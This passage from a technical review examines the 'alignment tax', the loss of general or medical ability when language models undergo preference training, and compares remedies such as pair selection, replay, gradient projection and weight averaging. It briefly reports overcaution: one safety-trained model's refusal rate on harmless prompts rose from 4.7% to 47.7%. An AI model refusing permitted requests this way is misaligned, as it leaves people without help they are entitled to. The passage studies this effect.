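The geometric theory behind Young's tax rate also suggests why training for one purpose affects another. It holds that an update changes an ability to the extent that the update moves the model's internal state along that ability's direction.

In a two-dimensional example, suppose safety points along (1, 0), drug knowledge along (−0.6, 0.8) and reading along (0.6, 0.8), and training can move the internal state by at most 1. The effect on each ability is the sum of the products of the matching coordinates of the movement and the ability's direction.

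| Update | Change in safety | Change in drug knowledge | Change in reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1.0 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | +0.8 | 0 | +0.96 |

The update (1, 0) optimises only for safety, which lowers drug knowledge (an alignment tax) and improves reading (an alignment bonus). The other update achieves a fifth less safety gain but leaves drug knowledge unchanged. Methods such as the one in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* are designed to produce updates like the second by removing the part that would disturb general abilities.

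Young's tax rate squares the overlap with safety, so it is 0.36 for both drug knowledge and reading, although one falls and the other rises. The overall rate is 1 because the two ability directions together cover the whole plane. By Young's definition, a rate of 1 means that any gain in safety requires a loss of ability, but the update (0.8, 0.6) improves safety without reducing either ability.

This account predicts that a wider model would have less chance overlap between safety and other abilities. In a space with $d$ dimensions, two random directions have an average squared overlap of $1/d$. With 4,096 dimensions and 100 abilities unrelated to safety, chance alone adds about 100/4,096, or 2.4%, to the tax rate. Overlap that comes from the tasks themselves would remain in a wider model. Young's example is chemistry, where the same knowledge serves legitimate work and the making of dangerous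 compounds. Toxic doses are a medical equivalent, since a worried parent and someone planning self-harm may need the same number.

Young did no experiments, and the theory assumes that updates are small and that abilities lie along straight lines. It has some indirect support. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes work in which the neurons most important for safety and for helpfulness overlapped heavily but needed different patterns of activity. Zhu and colleagues found that the directions for reasoning and safety pointed slightly against each other in their two Qwen models, with a typical overlap of −0.13. Squaring that overlap gives a rate of only 0.017, at which, by Young's formula, a developer could keep over 99% of the gain in one ability without reducing the other.

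But their results also suggest that movement along one direction can't predict the size of a loss. The larger and smaller models lost about the same amount of safety. Training moved the larger model's internal states clearly away from safety in the layers that mattered most, while the movements in the smaller model largely cancelled out between layers.

*The Geometry of Forgetting* studies the reverse problem, in which later training weakens safety behaviour. It estimates that the damage grows with the square of the update's size, so doubling the update would quadruple the loss. If abilities behave in the same way, small updates should reduce them very little, which would be another reason to stop training early.

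### Why a model's own samples may help

PPO and GRPO train a model on answers it has just written, whereas DPO usually uses a fixed set of answers that other models or people may have written. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with SFT and found that, when both reached the same performance on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. How much the model forgot depended on how far it had moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence on the new task.

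Suppose a model answers a question correctly in style A 30% of the time and in style B 1% of the time, and is otherwise wrong. Reinforcement learning mostly samples and rewards style A. If it eliminates the wrong answers and keeps the two styles in proportion, the KL divergence from the original model is −log 0.31, or about 1.2. SFT on examples that are all in style B can reach the same perfect score, but it changes the model far more, with a KL divergence of −log 0.01, or about 4.6.

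The table of four replies suggests another reason. A model's own samples are usually replies it was fairly likely to write. Pushing down the 60% reply spreads probability among the alternatives and almost doubles the probability of the specific warning, whereas pushing down the 5% reply makes the warning less likely. Ren and Sutherland also say their analysis helps explain why DPO works better on a model's own samples.

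A model can still lose abilities when it trains on its own samples. InstructGPT and OpenLLaMA both got worse at reading while learning from their own answers, and the 32B Olmo model lost factual recall in its final stage of reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues' chat models had written both answers in each preference pair, but still began complying with unsafe requests. *RL's Razor* compares reinforcement learning with SFT, so it doesn't show whether PPO or GRPO causes less forgetting than DPO.

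### Comparing the algorithms from the inside

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied six preference methods to three models with 3 to 4 billion weights, using LoRA. They trained probes to tell chosen answers from rejected ones and compared how easily the probes did this before and after preference training. They also used GPT-5.4-mini to mark the models' replies on MT-Bench, a test of conversation that includes mathematics, coding and writing. Results for two of the models are below. ORPO adds a preference term to SFT and needs no reference model.

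| Method | How easily probes could read preferences | MT-Bench, Llama-3.2-3B (6.33 before) | MT-Bench, Qwen3-4B (7.35 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | About the same | 6.23 | 7.37 |
| GRPO | More easily | 6.36 | 7.35 |
| DPO | Less easily | 6.45 | 7.39 |
| ORPO | Less easily | 2.12 | 5.41 |

DPO mostly kept the original model's features but rotated many of them, while ORPO weakened them. Both models scored slightly higher after DPO than before it, but scores fell sharply after ORPO. The scores therefore don't support the conclusion that DPO damages a model more than PPO or GRPO does. If a probe works less well after DPO, the model may only be storing the same information in a different arrangement.

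Sinha and colleagues measured how readable preferences are. They didn't test whether a particular fact or skill survived, or alter individual components to see which of them caused a change in behaviour. To connect their findings to the alignment tax, someone would have to find an ability that DPO had reduced, undo the rotation in the relevant layers and see whether the ability came back.

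## How to reduce the loss during and after training

Developers can reduce the alignment tax when choosing the preference pairs, setting the training objective or updating the weights, and after training ends. Most remedies also reduce the alignment gain, so a low tax is not enough to recommend one. Reasonable evidence supports two of the remedies that need the least computation, training on a small share of the pairs and averaging the weights from before and after training, though most of that evidence comes from models with 3 to 8 billion weights.

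### Choosing the preference pairs

Kim and colleagues give every pair three risk scores before training starts. One uses the reference margin, which is the chosen answer's average log-probability per token minus the rejected answer's, both under the reference model. In the earlier warfarin example, the reference model gave the warning a log-probability of −42 and the careless "yes" −38. If the warning has 30 tokens and the "yes" has 20, the averages are −1.4 and −1.9, and the margin is +0.5, which means the warning is already more likely per token under the reference model.

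A large margin in either direction counts as risky. For Llama, the score is 0.75 times a positive margin or 0.25 times the size of a negative one, because pairs the model already ranked correctly did more damage. The warfarin pair therefore scores 0.375. The other two scores are the difference in length between the answers (10 tokens here) and how much the pair's vocabulary overlaps with that of a sample of general test questions.

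To check each score, the team sorted the preference data by it, split them into fifths and trained Llama on each fifth separately.

| Score used for sorting | Tax, lowest-risk fifth | Tax, highest-risk fifth | Alignment gain, lowest-risk fifth | Alignment gain, highest-risk fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference margin | 0.08 | 3.48 | 3.33 | 1.75 |
| Length difference | 0.38 | 2.19 | 3.20 | 3.12 |
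| Similar vocabulary | 0.95 | 0.85 | 3.80 | 1.67 |

The reference margin is the most useful score, since the riskiest pairs by this measure caused a large loss and the model learned little from them. Pairs whose vocabulary resembles general text caused almost the same tax as other pairs, but the model learned less from them. Based on theory, Kim and colleagues had expected these pairs to interfere more with general abilities.

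The full method adds the three scores and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest total. Here are its results compared with those for all the pairs and for a random 5%.

| Model and data | All pairs: tax | All pairs: gain | Random 5%: tax | Random 5%: gain | Selected 5%: tax | Selected 5%: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, harmlessness | 5.42 | 8.67 | 1.08 | 7.00 | 0.93 | 10.82 |
| Llama, helpfulness | 5.35 | 3.76 | 2.09 | 3.16 | 0.86 | 4.61 |
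| Qwen, harmlessness | 1.49 | 8.06 | 0.70 | 3.46 | 0.13 | 8.37 |
| Qwen, helpfulness | 2.31 | 3.33 | 1.13 | 1.92 | 0.38 | 3.39 |

For Llama on harmlessness, 97% of the reduction in tax came from training on less data. The remaining 0.15 points are close to the 0.12 by which a single HumanEval problem moves the five-test mean. In the other three rows, using less data accounts for 58% to 73% of the reduction. Careful selection had a clearer effect on the alignment gain, which was always higher than with a random 5% of the pairs and also higher than with all the pairs, though sometimes only slightly.

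Using fewer pairs doesn't guarantee a lower tax. Kim and colleagues also tried Selective DPO, an existing method that keeps the pairs that separately trained models find easiest. With the same 5% budget on Llama and harmlessness, it gained 10.53 points but lost 5.41, as much as training on all the pairs. Easy pairs are probably often ones that the model already ranks correctly, the kind that counts as risky under the reference margin.

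Scoring the pairs takes at most one pass through the reference model, so the method needs little extra compute. But each result comes from one training run, and the team tuned the method's settings on held-out questions from the same benchmarks. If the general sample includes medical questions, the vocabulary score will also tend to remove pairs about drugs, and those may be the pairs that teach the model to warn about warfarin. Medical developers should therefore have someone read a sample of the pairs the filter removes.

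### Replaying earlier text

Replay mixes earlier training data into preference optimisation. For InstructGPT, OpenAI added a third term to the RLHF objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is a passage of pre-training text and $\gamma$ is the weight of the new term. The team set $\gamma$ to 27.8 and used eight passages for every answer the model wrote during training. With no examples in the prompt, the 175B model scored 43.68 on SQuAD after plain PPO and 59.85 after PPO with replay. GPT-3 scored 64.30, so replay recovered 78% of the loss. The model with replay scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still scored lower on SQuAD, DROP and translation.

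OpenAI tried a range of values for $\gamma$, the weight on replayed pretraining text, and found one that reversed the losses on SQuAD and DROP with only a small fall in reward. A stronger KL penalty worked much worse. Even with the KL coefficient $\beta$ at 2.0, 100 times the default, the losses remained and the reward fell considerably. Measuring the penalty from GPT-3 instead of the SFT model made little difference. A likely reason is that the KL penalty applies only to answers to the training prompts, while replay covers a much wider range of text.

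Most developers of open models don't release their pre-training data, so other people can't use this kind of replay on those models. Lin and colleagues chose OpenLLaMA-3B partly because its data are public. They replayed up to 1.6 billion tokens, four times as much text as they used for RLHF. This preserved reading comprehension better than model averaging did, but did worse on common sense and translation.

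The replayed text was only about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion tokens in the pre-training data (Lin and colleagues give 0.03%), so some abilities may hardly have appeared in it. A rare drug interaction could easily be missing from it. A developer of a medical model would probably do better to choose replay text that covers the facts the model must keep.

### Adjusting the DPO objective

In DPO, $\beta$ serves the same purpose as the KL penalty. Kim and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 0.5, and 0.1 gave a good balance between learning the preferences and keeping other abilities.

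Raising the KL penalty can protect ability but weaken the intended effect of the training. Lin and colleagues tried penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 with PPO and found that the larger ones only partly prevented forgetting. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* reports that models trained using GRPO without a KL penalty became much safer but lost a good deal of general ability, while those trained with the penalty kept their ability but lost much of the safety improvement.

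Another option is to add an SFT term, $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, which rewards the model for keeping the chosen answer probable. The DPO loss for the warfarin pair was 0.40 whether the answers ended at log-probabilities of −40 and −43 or at −44 and −47. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the new term adds 0.40 if the warning ends at −40 and 0.44 if it ends at −44, so training now favours keeping the warning more probable.

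There is little evidence that this term protects other abilities. Yuan's training included such a term and routing accuracy still fell by 30 points, though accuracy might have fallen further without it. Like the rest of the DPO loss, the term applies only to the training prompts. It is a reasonable safeguard against good answers becoming less likely, but a developer shouldn't rely on it to preserve arithmetic or drug knowledge.

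Training for less time need not make a model learn preferences less well. When Lin and colleagues ran DPO for up to three passes through the data, the DPO loss on held-out preferences was lowest after one pass.

### Projecting the update

Projection methods try to remove the part of each update that would harm other abilities before applying it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues take 100 to 200 examples of an ability they want to keep and compute the gradient of the model's loss on them. They then subtract the part of the safety gradient $g$ that lies along this gradient:

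$$\tilde{g} = g - (g \cdot u)\,u$$

Here $u$ is the ability's gradient scaled to length 1, and $g \cdot u$ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates.

Suppose a model has only two weights and its gradient for drug knowledge is (3, 4), so $u$ is (0.6, 0.8). If the safety gradient is (1, −2), then $g \cdot u$ = 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, and the projected gradient is (1, −2) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2). Training moves the weights against the gradient. The table shows the predicted effects of a step size of 0.1 for this safety gradient and for one of (2, 1).

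| Safety gradient | Gradient after projection | Safety loss, no projection | Safety loss, with projection | Drug-knowledge loss, no projection | Drug-knowledge loss, with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | (1.6, −1.2) | −0.5 | −0.4 | +0.5 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | (0.8, −0.6) | −0.5 | −0.1 | −1.0 | 0 |

When the safety gradient is (1, −2), projection keeps four fifths of the safety improvement and prevents the damage to drug knowledge. When it is (2, 1), the original update would have improved both safety and drug knowledge, and projection removes most of that improvement. Sun, Liu and colleagues' SAVeR² method avoids this by projecting only when the two gradients conflict ($g \cdot u$ is negative).

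The zeros in the table are first-order predictions, which treat the loss as a straight slope. Real losses curve, so some damage can remain. Sun, Liu and colleagues show that, with their method, the total is at most

$$\frac{L}{2}\sum_t \eta_t^2\,\lVert d_t\rVert^2$$

where $L$ measures how sharply the loss can curve, $\eta_t$ is the size of step $t$ and $d_t$ its direction. If $L$ is 1, the projected step (1.6, −1.2) could still raise the drug-knowledge loss by 0.5 × 0.01 × 4 = 0.02, and a hundred such steps could raise it by 2. Halving the step size and taking twice as many steps would cover the same distance and halve this worst case.

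The ability's gradient also changes as the model learns, so developers have to keep recomputing it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model scored only 3.33% at the start, and DPO lowered this to 1.57%. With projection, the score was 3.35% when the team recomputed the gradients every five steps, but 1.50% when they computed them only once.

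Projection protects only the abilities that the developer samples. When the examples contained only helpful answers, the SimpleQA score fell to 1.94%, and it was protected only when they included truthful answers. A developer who samples only mathematics and code therefore cannot be sure that the model will retain medical knowledge, such as facts about warfarin.

### Protecting a layer's outputs

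The null-space method works with the inputs to each layer, which the layer multiplies by a matrix of weights. Let $K$ hold the inputs that general text produces and $\Delta$ the change that training makes to the matrix. If $\Delta K = 0$, the layer's output for that text stays the same. For example, if every input in $K$ pointed along (0.6, 0.8), a change that responded only to the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6), would not affect the output.

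*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* records the inputs to the model's layers on 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code, then restricts each GRPO update to directions those inputs don't use. In theory, this keeps the layers' outputs for the recorded inputs unchanged, however large the update, but the guarantee covers only those inputs. In practice, inputs use nearly every direction at least slightly, so the method has to treat the least-used directions as unused, which makes the protection approximate.

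| Test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, harmful answers (%) | 7.50 | 0.18 |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful answers (%) | 34.15 | 16.81 |
| MMLU | 63.79 | 63.64 |
| GSM8K | 75.44 | 76.42 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate (%) | 96.15 | 93.23 |

The model became much safer and kept its scores on exam questions and arithmetic, with a small loss on AlpacaEval, which compares its answers to everyday requests with another model's. A training step took 85 seconds, compared with 108 for ordinary GRPO, because the method drops the KL penalty. But when the team recorded more general examples, the models kept more ability and gained less safety, because each protected direction further limits what safety training can change.

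None of the study's 14 benchmarks measures how often the model refuses harmless questions. The reward came from a safety classifier, which would presumably rate almost any refusal as safe, so the model could have become overcautious without much effect on the benchmark scores.

In SAVeR², Sun, Liu and colleagues trained a 7B reasoning model with projection to protect its reasoning, and its refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 4.7% to 47.7%. Adding harmless prompts to the training data brought the rate down to 22.3%, still nearly five times the original.

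The claim that SAVeR² effectively eliminates the safety tax is also too strong. The 7B model solved 56 of LiveCodeBench's 166 programming problems after training, down from 66. When trained without projection, it solved 54, so projection accounts for at most two of the solved problems, though it helped more in mathematics. When the team applied the method to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, its MMLU score fell from 86.63 to 85.29.

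### Averaging the weights

Model averaging needs no further training. A developer takes the weights from before preference optimisation, $\theta_0$, and those from after it, $\theta$, and mixes them:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

Lin and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.2$, the share given to the model after RLHF. The averaged model keeps a fifth of each change made in training, so a weight that had moved from 3.0 to 3.5 would become 3.1. In their tests, this model scored about as well on the preferences as the fully trained model and had a smaller alignment tax.

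A simplified model helps explain why such a small share can bring much of the benefit with little of the damage. Suppose the loss on old tasks is a quadratic bowl with its lowest point at the old weights, and the loss on preferences is a quadratic bowl with its lowest point at the new ones. Moving a share $\alpha$ of the way from the old weights to the new ones causes $\alpha^2$ of the full damage and brings $1-(1-\alpha)^2$ of the full benefit. With $\alpha = 0.2$, that is 4% of the damage and 36% of the benefit; with $\alpha = 0.5$, it is 25% and 75%. The early part of the move does little harm because the bottom of a bowl is nearly flat.

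Lin and colleagues suggest instead that the two models rely on partly different features of the text, and that an averaged model is less likely to fail because it can use both sets. They prove this only for a simple classifier. They also found that averaging just the first eight of OpenLLaMA's 26 layers could improve both the reward and the scores on other tasks. This supports their explanation because early layers tend to capture basic features of language, which should be useful for almost any task.

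Because of that result, they developed a layer-wise version, which splits the model into three blocks of layers and gives each its own $\alpha$, while keeping the mean of the three values fixed. They choose the values that make about 2,000 highly rewarded answers from the RLHF model most probable under the mixed model. This requires no examples of the abilities they want to protect. Splitting the model into six or nine blocks worked slightly less well, probably because the extra parameters led to overfitting.

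They also applied the layer-wise version, with a mean $\alpha$ of 0.2, to two public 7B models that other developers had trained with DPO.

| Model | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Reading (F1) | Common sense (%) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| After averaging | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
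| After averaging | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score rose, including the win rate, so averaging does not seem to have reduced these models' alignment gain. The improvements are small, though. The largest rise in win rate amounts to about ten of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts.

On OpenLLaMA-3B, Lin and colleagues compared averaging with stopping after two, four, six or eight of the ten training rounds, penalising changes to the weights, using LoRA, and training the model to imitate its earlier outputs. These other methods all reduced the tax, but they also reduced the reward. For a given reward, averaging nearly always preserved more ability. It is also easy to tune, since a developer can try many values of $\alpha$ without retraining the model.

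### A later side-by-side test

Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested averaging again in 2026, along with LoRA, replay and their own projection method. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO on 10,000 safety examples. StrongReject measures how well a model resists harmful requests. The last column gives the share of DPO's StrongReject improvement that remained with each remedy.

| Training | StrongReject | MMLU | IFEval | Safety gain kept |
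|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.59 | 71.07 | 67.28 | |
| DPO | 97.66 | 66.21 | 41.22 | 100% |
| DPO with averaging | 73.22 | 70.36 | 63.36 | 40% |
| DPO with LoRA | 87.35 | 69.64 | 58.99 | 75% |
| DPO with replay | 57.28 | 71.36 | 64.51 | 2% |
| DPO with projection | 85.89 | 71.57 | 63.77 | 71% |

Averaging recovered most of the lost ability, as Lin and colleagues found, but in this study it also removed more than half of the safety gain. The same happened, to varying degrees, with both models and all three training recipes tested, and averaging lowered the StrongReject score by 13 to 24 points. Lin and colleagues judged alignment mainly by reward and helpfulness. Refusing harmful requests may require keeping more of the weight change than being helpful does, or a larger $\alpha$ might have worked better here.

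Replay removed almost all of the safety gain. The team had no access to the models' pre-training text, so it mixed in 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a collection of general prompts with rated answers. The result suggests that general preference data are a risky substitute for pre-training text, but it doesn't contradict InstructGPT's result. Replay was also the slowest option. In the SFT version of the experiment, training took 1 hour 49 minutes on its own, 2 hours 56 minutes with projection and 4 hours 5 minutes with replay.

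LoRA was unreliable, despite its good results in the table. When the team trained Llama with SFT and then DPO, its IFEval score fell to 43.25 with ordinary training and to 16.82 with LoRA.

Projection gave the best balance in this test, but its inventors ran the comparison, and their headline figure overstates its benefit. That figure is the average percentage change across ten benchmarks, so a rise from 1.90 to 3.05 on SimpleQA counts for more than a 29-point rise on StrongReject. The average also obscures a fall from 89.85 to 75.86 on a test of whether the model avoids stereotypes.

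### Which remedy to try

These studies didn't test pair selection and averaging together, so their combined effect is unknown. Both need few enough resources for a developer to try, provided that later tests cover safety and needless refusals as well as ability.

| Situation | What to try | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the pre-training data and a larger budget | Replay | Several times more text per training step | The sample may leave out rare facts |
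| No pre-training data | Pair selection, or projection if the tax is still too high | The reference model; for projection, 100–200 examples of each ability to protect | Projection doesn't protect abilities that nobody sampled |
| Can't retrain, but has the weights from before and after | Model averaging, starting at $\alpha = 0.2$ and testing higher values | Enough computing power to test several mixtures | May undo much of the safety training |
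| Can use the model only through a company's service | Worked examples in the prompt | A few correct examples | Helps when the model misreads the task, but may not restore lost knowledge |
| Small training budget | One pass over a selected 5% of the pairs, then averaging | One scoring pass through the reference model | With too few pairs, or badly chosen ones, the model may learn little: Qwen got less than half of its harmlessness gain from a random 5% |

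## What preference tuning has done to medical models

Preference optimisation has changed how some medical models answer, but there is little direct evidence that it has erased medical knowledge. Two projects each tested a model on medical exam questions just before and just after DPO, and every score changed by less than three points, and most rose. Other studies tested models only on the task they had just learned, or combined preference optimisation with other training. The worst result comes from a model for infertility care, whose diagnosis score fell by more than half after DPO, even though its training covered diagnosis.

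A model's answers can become more cautious, vaguer or more likely to favour one treatment without any loss of knowledge.

### Exam scores just before and after DPO

The most direct measurement comes from Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Aqulia-Med LLM* (the title misspells the model's name, Aquila-Med). They continued training a Chinese-English model with 7 billion weights on medical text, fine-tuned it on about 320,000 medical examples and then ran DPO on 12,727 preference pairs.

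About 9,000 of these pairs were "subjective". For each, GPT-4 answered a medical question in the role of a helpful doctor, then judged whether its own answer or the existing one was better. The other 3,708 were "objective" pairs, made from questions with known answers, such as multiple-choice questions, with the correct option as the chosen answer and a random wrong option as the rejected one. Zhao and colleagues added the objective pairs to reduce the alignment tax that earlier work had reported.

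The idea fits the way DPO works. The loss normally has no term for medical accuracy, but an objective pair adds one. For example, when the question is which painkiller is riskiest with warfarin, and the pair has ibuprofen as the chosen answer and paracetamol as the rejected one, the loss rises if the model shifts towards paracetamol. This may not protect facts that appear in no pair.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | Change |
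|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, medical subjects (English) | 56.2 | 56.4 | +0.2 |
| C-Eval, medical subjects (Chinese) | 50.44 | 53.10 | +2.66 |
| CMB-Exam, medical qualifying exams (Chinese) | 47.63 | 47.12 | −0.51 |

These scores measure medical knowledge, and they show almost no alignment tax. The C-Eval gain is probably only about three questions, since its medical subjects have roughly a hundred validation questions in total. CMB-Exam is much larger, with 11,200 questions. If a tenth of its answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right, the 90% interval for the change in score would run from about −1.0 to 0 points, well inside an equivalence margin of 2 points.

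Nobody knows whether the objective pairs preserved Aquila-Med's scores. Zhao and colleagues didn't train a version without them, and the scores might have held anyway because DPO lasted only about 400 steps at a low learning rate. The SFT data also drew partly on CMB-Exam questions, and the preference pairs followed the same distribution, so this test may not be independent of the preference data. A fair experiment would replace the objective pairs with the same number of subjective ones, keep everything else fixed and compare the exam scores.

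In *MedLLM*, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with a tiny model of 0.1 billion weights. They trained a separate version for each of three medical tests, first with SFT on the correct answers and then with DPO on pairs that set the correct answer against each wrong one. MMLU has no training questions, so for its medical subjects they used the version trained on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions. MMLU was therefore the only one of the four tests with no preference data of its own.

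| Test | After SFT (%) | After DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, medical subjects | 29.7 | 32.4 |
| MedMCQA | 33.9 | 34.9 |
| MedQA | 26.6 | 28.1 |
| PubMedQA (questions about a research abstract) | 57.9 | 58.2 |
| Mean | 37.0 | 38.4 |

The paper's text mentions a slight fall on MMLU, but both of its results tables show a rise of 2.7 points, or about 50 of 1,862 questions. That rise is a small alignment bonus by the definition used here.

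DPO had a much larger effect on the margin, the average gap in log-probability between right and wrong answers. The margin grew 5.2-fold, from 0.10 to 0.54, so a right answer went from being typically 1.1 times as probable as a wrong one to 1.7 times. Accuracy barely rose because it improves only when the right answer overtakes the most probable wrong one. Suppose training raises the right option from 40% to 60% and lowers the best wrong option from 30% to 15%. The margin rises, but the model was already correct. On another question, the right option might rise from 20% to 25% while the best wrong option falls from 45% to 40%. The margin rises again, but the model is still wrong.

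Rahman and colleagues conclude that DPO sharpened distinctions the model could already make and added little knowledge. That seems right, but the experiment is a weak test of forgetting. Guessing would score 25% on MedQA, so a model that scores 26.6% has almost no measurable knowledge to forget.

### Scores that combine several stages

For larger models, the published scores often reflect other training as well as preference optimisation. Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues (2026), in *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs*, built four medical models on base models from Meta and Alibaba. They fine-tuned each on about 2 million examples, most of them medical. They then merged its weights with those of the same company's chat version of the model, and ran DPO on about 250,000 medical, general and safety pairs. A final round of DPO taught the models to resist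 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

| Model | MedQA: base | MedQA: company's chat version | MedQA: Aloe | MMLU medical: base | MMLU medical: company's chat version | MMLU medical: Aloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.34 | 61.59 | 65.36 | 77.40 | 77.92 | 79.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.94 | 63.71 | 64.65 | 72.52 | 75.72 | 76.50 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.28 | 79.73 | 79.73 | 83.72 | 87.45 | 88.44 |
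| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.16 | 77.85 | 80.68 | 88.40 | 88.81 | 89.20 |

All four Aloe models beat their base models on both tests, so the full recipe caused no net loss there. But gains from SFT could have offset a loss from DPO. The SFT data included worked answers to more than 190,000 training questions from MedQA and MedMCQA, which should raise scores on those exams. The 8B model's 4.7-point gain on MedQA could, for example, be a gain of 7 from SFT and merging followed by a loss of 2.3 from DPO. Scores for the merged models just before DPO would settle this, but the main results compare only base, chat and finished models.

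Those missing scores would be especially useful because Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues ran DPO in stages. They split the first set of pairs into five parts and used the model from each part as the reference model for the next. DPO limits drift only from the current reference model, so nothing tied the final model directly to the merged one. The team found that this worked better than several passes over the full dataset, which led to overfitting or poorer results.

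The middle columns of the table show how medical scores changed after general-purpose tuning. Meta's chat versions scored 3 to 4 points higher than their base models on both tests. Alibaba's 7B chat version scored 2.8 points lower than its base model on MedQA, and fell from 59.91% to 56.18% on MedMCQA. The MedMCQA fall is about 156 questions out of 4,183, which is too many to be explained by the choice of questions. But both companies used SFT as well as preference training, so preference optimisation may not be the cause. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues suggest that Meta's tuning data may have contained medical material, which would help explain why its models improved.

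OpenAI's exam results for GPT-4 isolate the effect of RLHF, but the small drop on practice questions for doctors could be noise. Those results and the ones for Alibaba's 7B model give some reason to suspect that general tuning can lower a model's medical knowledge scores by a few points, but neither set establishes that preference optimisation does so.

A model that does better on medical exams can also do worse on other medical tasks. BioRED tests whether a model can identify how a chemical, gene or disease mentioned in a text relates to another, which is fairly close to recognising a drug interaction. The 7B Aloe model beat Alibaba's chat version on every medical exam, but got 44.9% right on BioRED, compared with 54.3% for Alibaba's. The other three Aloe models were within 3.5 points of the models they were compared with, two above and one below.

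Behaviour changed more clearly, at least in the large models, which gave unsafe answers to 7% and 8% of jailbreak prompts, about half the rate of the company chat versions. The 8B model became less safe than Meta's version, giving unsafe answers to 22% of the prompts against 17%. When 49 doctors made 695 choices between answers to ordinary health questions from Reddit, no large model won significantly more often than another.

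### Clinical tasks and medical images

Several studies report that DPO improves performance on the task a developer wants done, but these gains don't measure the alignment tax. In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained separate versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for several clinical tasks. F1 in this table combines the share of relevant cases a model finds with the share of its flagged cases that are correct.

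| Task | Llama: original | Llama: SFT | Llama: DPO | Mistral: original | Mistral: SFT | Mistral: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended MedQA questions (% right) | 7 | 28 | 36 | 22 | 33 | 40 |
| Who should answer a patient's message (F1) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Whether the message is urgent (F1) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Spotting a urinary infection (F1) | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
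| Summarising hospital notes (1–5) | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 |

(For Mistral's SFT score on the second task, the abstract gives 0.52 and the results section 0.58.)

DPO added 7 or 8 points to the SFT score on exam questions and improved the models' choice of who should reply. It made no significant difference to spotting urinary infections, where the rule was simple and SFT had already brought the models close to a perfect score. GPT-4 wrote the preferred summaries and marked the results, so some of the gain in summarising may reflect closer imitation of GPT-4.

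Llama's rise from 7% to 36% is probably not all due to new knowledge. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found that the slightly later Llama 3.1 8B picks the right option on 64% of MedQA questions, so the original Llama 3 had probably already learned many of the answers but didn't produce them when it had no options to choose from. Savage and colleagues tested each version only on the task it was trained for, so their results show improvement on that task but not whether the version that sorts messages by urgency got worse at exam questions. Running every test on every version would have shown this without any more training.

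Work on medical images suggests that DPO should not be credited with every improvement. In *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of DPO to two models that read images and text, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision. Some kinds contrasted a good answer with a bad one, and others the original image with a blurred or cropped copy.

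All nine preference-tuning methods raised accuracy on questions about images. LLaVA-Med's accuracy rose from 38.7% to between 39.0% and 42.0%, and HuatuoGPT-Vision's from 49.1% to between 49.6% and 53.2%. But supervised fine-tuning on the same material reached 41.0% and 51.9%, so much of the benefit may come from more training.

LLaVA-Med often got worse at a different task, writing chest X-ray reports. The original model's reports covered 15.8% of the findings in the reference reports, and coverage fell in seven of the nine DPO versions, to as low as 10.8%. This is closer to an alignment tax, but SFT also lowered coverage, to 11.0%, so the preference part of the training probably did not cause the drop. HuatuoGPT-Vision's coverage changed by less than a point in every version.

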